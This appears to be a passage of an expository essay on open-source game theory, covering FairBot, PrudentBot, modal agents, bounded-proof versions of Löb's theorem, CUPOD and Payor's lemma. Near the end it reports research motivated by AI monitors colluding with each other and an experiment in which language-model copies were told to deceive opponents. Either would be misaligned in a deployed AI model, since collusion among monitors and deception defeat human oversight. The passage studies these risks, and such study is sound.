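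DefectBot is the program that always defects. When FairBot plays against it, q is ⊥ and the first equation becomes p ↔ □⊥. So FairBot cooperates only if PA is inconsistent, and since PA is consistent, FairBot defects. PA cannot prove that FairBot defects, because that would amount to proving ¬□⊥. PA+1 can prove it, because it has ¬□⊥ as an axiom.

### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, the program that always cooperates, and gets a payoff of 2 when it could have got 3 by defecting. Bárász and his colleagues use an example to answer the objection that it is unfair to take advantage of such a program. A person with a cold must decide whether to go out and infect others. The virus could mutate and make the person much sicker, but it almost certainly won't, whatever the person does. In this respect the virus is like CooperateBot, yet nobody thinks they should infect their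 friends to return the favor.

Their second agent, PrudentBot, cooperates with an opponent X if and only if

- PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot, and
- PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot.

PA+1 proves a sentence A exactly when PA proves ¬□⊥ → A. If X(Z) means that X cooperates with Z, PrudentBot's rule is therefore

PrudentBot(X) ↔ □X(PrudentBot) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬X(DefectBot)).

The table gives the solutions for four opponents.

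| Opponent | PrudentBot cooperates if and only if | Opponent cooperates if and only if | PrudentBot gets | FairBot would get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | ⊤ | ⊤ | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | ⊤ | ⊤ | 2 | 2 |
| CooperateBot | □□⊥ | ⊤ | 3 | 2 |
| DefectBot | □⊥ | ⊥ | 1 | 1 |

To cooperate with FairBot, PrudentBot must check that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot only if □⊥, so PrudentBot's second condition becomes □(¬□⊥ → ¬□⊥), which is a theorem. The two programs then satisfy the same equations as two FairBots, so they cooperate. PrudentBot also cooperates with DefectBot only if □⊥, so it cooperates with itself for the same reason. Against CooperateBot, the second condition becomes □(¬□⊥ → ⊥), which is equivalent to □□⊥. This is false, so PrudentBot defects.

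If PrudentBot used PA for both searches, its second condition for FairBot would be □¬□⊥, which is equivalent to □⊥ and therefore false. PrudentBot would then defect against FairBot and against itself, because PA cannot prove that either of them defects against DefectBot. A theory stronger than PA+1 would also work for the second search and would let PrudentBot cooperate with more opponents.

### Modal agents

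FairBot and PrudentBot are both modal agents. An agent X is modal if there are finitely many modal agents Y₁, ..., Yₙ, all defined before X, and a modal formula A with every letter inside a box, such that for every opponent Z, PA proves

X(Z) ↔ A(Z(X), Z(Y₁), ..., Z(Yₙ)).

X's action depends only on what PA can prove about how its opponent acts toward X and some simpler agents. FairBot uses no simpler agents, and PrudentBot uses DefectBot.

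When two modal agents meet, we can solve their equations by the method for simultaneous fixed points. The solution is unique and contains no letters, so we can calculate the outcome with ranks, and two of the six authors wrote a computer program that does this. The outcome depends only on the agents' formulas, so two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. They also cooperate if they use incompatible theories, such as PA+1 and PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent, because both theories contain PA, and the argument from Löb's theorem works in PA. The program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself is not a modal agent, since it treats programs differently even when PA proves that they behave alike.

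PrudentBot checks how its opponent treats a third program, and any modal agent needs such a check if it is to achieve mutual cooperation with FairBot and still defect against CooperateBot. Suppose X uses no simpler agents, so that X(Z) ↔ A(Z(X)), and suppose X and FairBot cooperate with each other. FairBot cooperates only if PA proves X(FairBot), and PA then also proves that FairBot cooperates with X. So PA proves that X(FairBot) is equivalent to A(⊤). X(CooperateBot) is also equivalent to A(⊤), because CooperateBot always cooperates. X therefore cooperates with CooperateBot too.

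### Why no agent is best

No program does best against every opponent, because for any program X some opponent cooperates with everyone except X. Restricting the opponents to modal agents does not help much, because if two modal agents X and Y ever act differently against a modal agent, some modal agent cooperates with X and defects against Y. For example, TrollBot cooperates with a program exactly when PA proves that the program cooperates with DefectBot, so it cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against PrudentBot.

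Modal agents also fail to cooperate with some opponents that would cooperate under slightly different conditions. Take an agent W that cooperates with X if and only if

¬□ᴷ⁺¹⊥ ∧ □(¬□ᴷ⊥ → X(W)).

W behaves like FairBot with a delay: it defects at ranks 0 to K whatever its opponent does. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* states without proof that a modal agent X that defects against DefectBot cannot achieve mutual cooperation with W if K is large enough. We can see why with ranks. X(DefectBot) is false from some rank on. If K is at least that large, X also defects against W at rank K, because its action there depends only on lower ranks, where W and DefectBot act alike. This makes the boxed formula in W's rule false at every higher rank, so W never cooperates with X.

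Bárász and his colleagues still consider PrudentBot good enough for the modal agents one might expect to meet, since nobody would have much reason to build TrollBot. They leave open whether "optimal" can be usefully defined for modal agents. They answer "no, not yet" to the question of whether their results imply that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in the one-shot game. Their reason is that real agents do not exchange source code perfectly and cannot search for proofs without limit.

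### Searches that must stop

FairBotₖ searches only for proofs of at most k characters and defects if it finds none. For large k, it cooperates with itself, by a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. This is surprising because it seems that no finite proof could contain an endless chain of "I cooperate if you cooperate if I cooperate". Critch reports that he asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what FairBotₖ does against itself, and all of them either got the answer wrong or gave an invalid argument for it.

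Write □ₖA for "A has a proof of at most k characters", and let p(k) be a statement about the number k. Critch's theorem is that if the proof system proves

for every k, □_f(k) p(k) → p(k),

and f grows fast enough, then for some number m the system proves p(k) for all k > m.

How fast f must grow depends on the proof system. Critch assumes that the system can write a number k in about log k symbols and can introduce abbreviations in the middle of a proof. He also needs a limit on the length of the proofs that D3 guarantees. Let E(k) be large enough that whenever A has a proof of at most k characters, the system can prove in at most E(k) characters that A has such a proof. Then f(k) must eventually exceed E(c log k) for every constant c. Critch expects E to be roughly linear in practice, in which case f only has to grow faster than log k.

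The proof follows the standard proof of Löb's theorem but also keeps track of proof lengths. The self-referential sentence ψ(k) is equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)". Each use of D2 or D3 allows for longer proofs, so g has to grow more slowly than f. Near the end, we need a short proof of ψ(k) for each large k. One proof of fixed length covers all of them, and applying it to a particular k adds only about log k characters, so for large k the result has fewer than g(k) characters.

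Let p(k) mean that FairBotₖ cooperates with itself, and let f(k) = k. If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, FairBotₖ finds it and cooperates, so the theorem applies.

Critch also extends the result to pairs of different programs. Each must cooperate whenever there is a proof of at most k + G(ℓ) characters that its opponent will cooperate, where ℓ is the length of the opponent's code. If G grows fast enough, any two such programs cooperate once their values of k are large enough. When E is linear, G(ℓ) = 7ℓ² grows fast enough.

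The theorem limits the length of the proofs, but finding one by going through all strings in alphabetical order still takes time exponential in its length. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) point out in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* that the theorem holds for any search order, so a program that tries the right proof first can stop almost at once. They conjecture that two programs of this kind could find the proof and cooperate on an ordinary computer.

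Ahrenbach objects that such an agent does not resemble a rational human interacting with the external world, because provability logic lacks the law that what is known is true. This seems a fair point about human knowledge, but it does not affect the result, which concerns only what programs do with proofs about code.

### Cooperating unless there is a proof of defection

FairBotₖ defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates. Critch and colleagues compare it with CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection"), which cooperates unless it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent defects. CUPOD seems the nicer of the two because, if the proof system is sound, it never defects against an opponent that cooperates with it.

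For a large proof-length limit k, CUPOD defects against itself. In the version without a limit, let r and s mean that the first and second CUPOD defect. Then r ↔ □s and s ↔ □r. These are the equations for two FairBots, with defection in place of cooperation, so both r and s are true. Critch's theorem gives the same result for the version with a limit. Löb's theorem can therefore lead to mutual cooperation or mutual defection, depending on which action the programs take when they find a proof that the other takes it.

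With k = 10, CUPOD cooperates even with DefectBot, because no proof that DefectBot defects is that short. With k = 10⁹, it finds such a proof and defects.

Another program in the 2022 paper defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and cooperates otherwise. The paper marks its game against CooperateBot as an easy exercise and gives mutual cooperation as the answer. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* reports that this answer is wrong. Let r mean that the program defects. CooperateBot never defects, so the conditional is equivalent to r, and the equation is r ↔ □r. By Löb's theorem, r is provable, so the program defects. Like the agent that takes 5 dollars, it acts on a conditional that is true only because the program makes its antecedent false.

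A related program cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". Two such programs satisfy p ↔ □(p → q) and q ↔ □(q → p). Exchanging p and q leaves this pair of equations unchanged, so p and q are equivalent because the solution is unique. Then p → q and q → p are both theorems, so both programs cooperate.

The outcome when FairBotₖ plays CUPOD with the same k was an open problem in the 2022 paper. Without limits on proof length, ranks determine the outcome. Let p mean that FairBot cooperates and r that CUPOD defects, so that p ↔ □¬r and r ↔ □¬p. Both are true at rank 0 and false at every higher rank, so FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates.

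When the programs search only for proofs up to length k, *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* proves the same result for every k in a particular proof system. The system's axioms treat its constants for "cooperate" and "defect" alike, so exchanging the two throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The exchange also turns FairBotₖ into CUPOD, so the two programs must take opposite actions against each other. Since no opponent can exploit FairBotₖ, it must be the one that defects. Critch and colleagues had considered an argument from symmetry but rejected it because exchanging the actions in the programs does not exchange them inside the proof checker. The new proof uses a proof checker that treats both actions alike, so it does not automatically apply to other systems.

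### Proving that a search fails

Critch and colleagues also ask whether there is a version of PrudentBot with limits on proof length. To cooperate with FairBotₖ, PrudentBot must prove that FairBotₖ defects against DefectBot, which means proving that FairBotₖ's search for a proof of at most k characters fails. Without limits, PA+1 proves this from the consistency of PA. A system with limits can prove, for any particular n, that no contradiction has a proof of at most n characters, because it can check the finitely many strings of that length. Nobody knows whether it can always do this with a proof of about n characters.

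When a proof search fails, there may be no proof of that failure short enough for the same search to find. For example, a program might search for a proof of at most k characters that it defects against itself, then cooperate if it finds one and defect otherwise. If such a proof existed, the program would cooperate, contradicting the soundness of the proof system. So the search fails and the program defects. The sentence "this program defects against itself" is therefore true but has no proof of at most k characters.

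Suppose a program searches for a proof of at most k characters that its opponent is CUPOD, defects if it finds one, and cooperates otherwise. Against FairBotₖ the search fails, so the program cooperates. FairBotₖ cooperates in return only if it can prove within k characters that the search fails, but we don't know whether it can.

For each of its other results, the paper either gives a theorem checked in Lean 4 or states how the result depends on such open questions. Language models wrote most of the code, which has about 159,000 lines, but readers do not have to trust the models because Lean checks every step of the proofs. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, includes this work alongside the original theorem about FairBot, which its author calls "deeply surprising".

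### Payor's lemma

Löb's theorem uses a self-referential sentence that has little obvious connection with the agents. James Payor found a lemma that gives a similar kind of cooperation without it:

If □(□x → x) → x is a theorem, so is x.

Critch gives the proof in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (2023):

1. x → (□x → x), a tautology.
2. □x → □(□x → x), from line 1 by boxing both sides.
3. □(□x → x) → x, by assumption.
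4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), from line 4 by necessitation.
6. x, from lines 3 and 5.

The proof uses only necessitation and distribution, so the lemma holds in K, without Löb's axiom or even □A → □□A. A commenter on Critch's *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023) gives an argument using possible worlds. Suppose the assumption holds at every world but x is false at some world u. Then □(□x → x) is false at u, so u sees a world v where □x is true and x is false. By the same reasoning, v sees a world where x is false, which contradicts □x being true at v.

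Löb's theorem assumes □x → x, which is line 4 here, so Payor's lemma requires a stronger assumption. However, its proof needs neither D3 nor the diagonal lemma. In G, □(□x → x) is equivalent to □x, so the two assumptions are equivalent and the lemma adds nothing new.

Critch applies Payor's lemma to a group. Let E mean that everyone in the group cooperates, and let □E mean that all the members can prove E. Each member cooperates if it can prove □E → E, that is, if it can prove that everyone cooperates whenever all the members can prove that everyone will. If all the members can prove □E → E, they all cooperate, so □(□E → E) → E. By the lemma, E is provable, and everyone cooperates. Critch counts about 6 lines of logic for this proof, compared with about 18 for a proof that first establishes Löb's theorem.

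The two-player version of this strategy is equivalent to FairBot. The agent cooperates if it can prove "if my cooperation is provable, my opponent cooperates". If a stands for "the agent cooperates" and b for "the opponent cooperates", then a ↔ □(□a → b). If b is provable, then so is □a → b, and the agent cooperates. Conversely, if the agent cooperates, PA proves both □a and □a → b, and hence b. So a is equivalent to □b, as it is for FairBot.

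Another commenter worries that a member could prove that E is unprovable. Then □E → E would be vacuously provable, and the member would cooperate even though others might defect. This cannot happen in PA, because PA never proves that a sentence is unprovable. So Gödel's second incompleteness theorem still protects the agent, even though the proof of cooperation doesn't use it. The protection may fail if the proof searches have limits, because a system can prove that E has no short proof. An agent whose own search allows much longer proofs might then cooperate with DefectBot, so any practical version will need to choose these limits carefully.

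### Whether the fixed point is needed

In 2022, some months before the lemma appeared, Critch and colleagues had conjectured that Löb's theorem itself has a proof without the sentence ψ ↔ (□ψ → A). Their idea was to construct a whole proof that refers to itself:

1. This proof is a proof of A.
2. Therefore □A.
3. By assumption, □A → A.
4. Therefore A.

They hoped institutions could use such an argument. If two companies were each already organised to cooperate once sure the other would, they could inspect each other and sign a statement predicting their cooperation. Both companies' existing policies would make the statement true, even though it would not be a contract.

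Payor's lemma does not prove the conjecture, because its assumption is stronger than that of Löb's theorem. Any proof of Löb's theorem must use some fact about provability beyond D1, D2 and D3, because K4 has modal counterparts of all three but is not closed under Löb's rule. The conjectured proof would use a proof that refers to itself, so it would replace one kind of self-reference with another.

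The lemma removes the need for an additional self-referential sentence in the proof, but the agents themselves are no less self-referential. Each member of Critch's group acts on a sentence E that is partly about that member's own action, so E still satisfies a fixed-point equation.

Payor's lemma may be most attractive for agents that use probabilities. In *Comparing Payor & Löb*, Abram Demski explains why Löb's theorem is unsuitable for them. In G, believing that your belief in x would be reliable (□(□x → x)) amounts to believing x. But someone can be almost certain that their opinion about x is accurate and still think x very unlikely. Demski adds that a small difference between the agents' proof systems can prevent cooperation through Löb's theorem. In *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* he proves a version of the lemma for probabilities, but says he is not satisfied that its assumptions are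 reasonable.

### Simulation, partial information and language models

Programs can also cooperate by simulating each other if they can avoid an endless chain of simulations. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the result. Two such programs eventually stop and cooperate. He argued that this takes less computation than searching for proofs. Critch and colleagues reply that proofs could be faster if programs first try hypotheses that would cut the chain short.

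Both methods assume that each program sees all of the other's code. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* also studies programs that have only partial information. It is motivated by the concern that AI systems meant to check each other might collude instead. The paper proves that if each player can change what its program does without changing what the opponent sees, the pure equilibria have the same outcomes as in the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means mutual defection.

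The paper then tests a set of eight programs, including FairBotₖ, CUPOD, CooperateBot and DefectBot. With full information, mutual defection remains an equilibrium, but there are also equilibria in which both players always cooperate. In all of these, each player chooses FairBotₖ with probability at least 1/9. The paper also simulates populations in which programs that score above average become more common. With full information, every simulated population ended in full cooperation. With less information, cooperation generally fell, apart from some narrow ranges where information was already low. These results depend on the choice of programs. They also assume an answer to an open question, whether a search involved in two of the games succeeds. Under the opposite assumption, 95.9% of the populations still reached full cooperation.

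In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested language models on reading and writing such programs. They first gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate in all 10 rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right for 88% of the programs when the strategy names were hidden, and for 84% when all the names in the code were scrambled.

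In one experiment, copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. After each set of 10 rounds, each copy could read its opponent's last program and rewrite its own. Some copies were told to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive when it helped. The deceptive copies did not do much better than their opponents.

The experiment shows that language models can use an opponent's code when choosing a strategy, but it provides little evidence about cooperation through Löb's theorem. The programs analysed code without searching for formal proofs, and they played repeated games, where players can also cooperate by rewarding and punishing each other's earlier moves.
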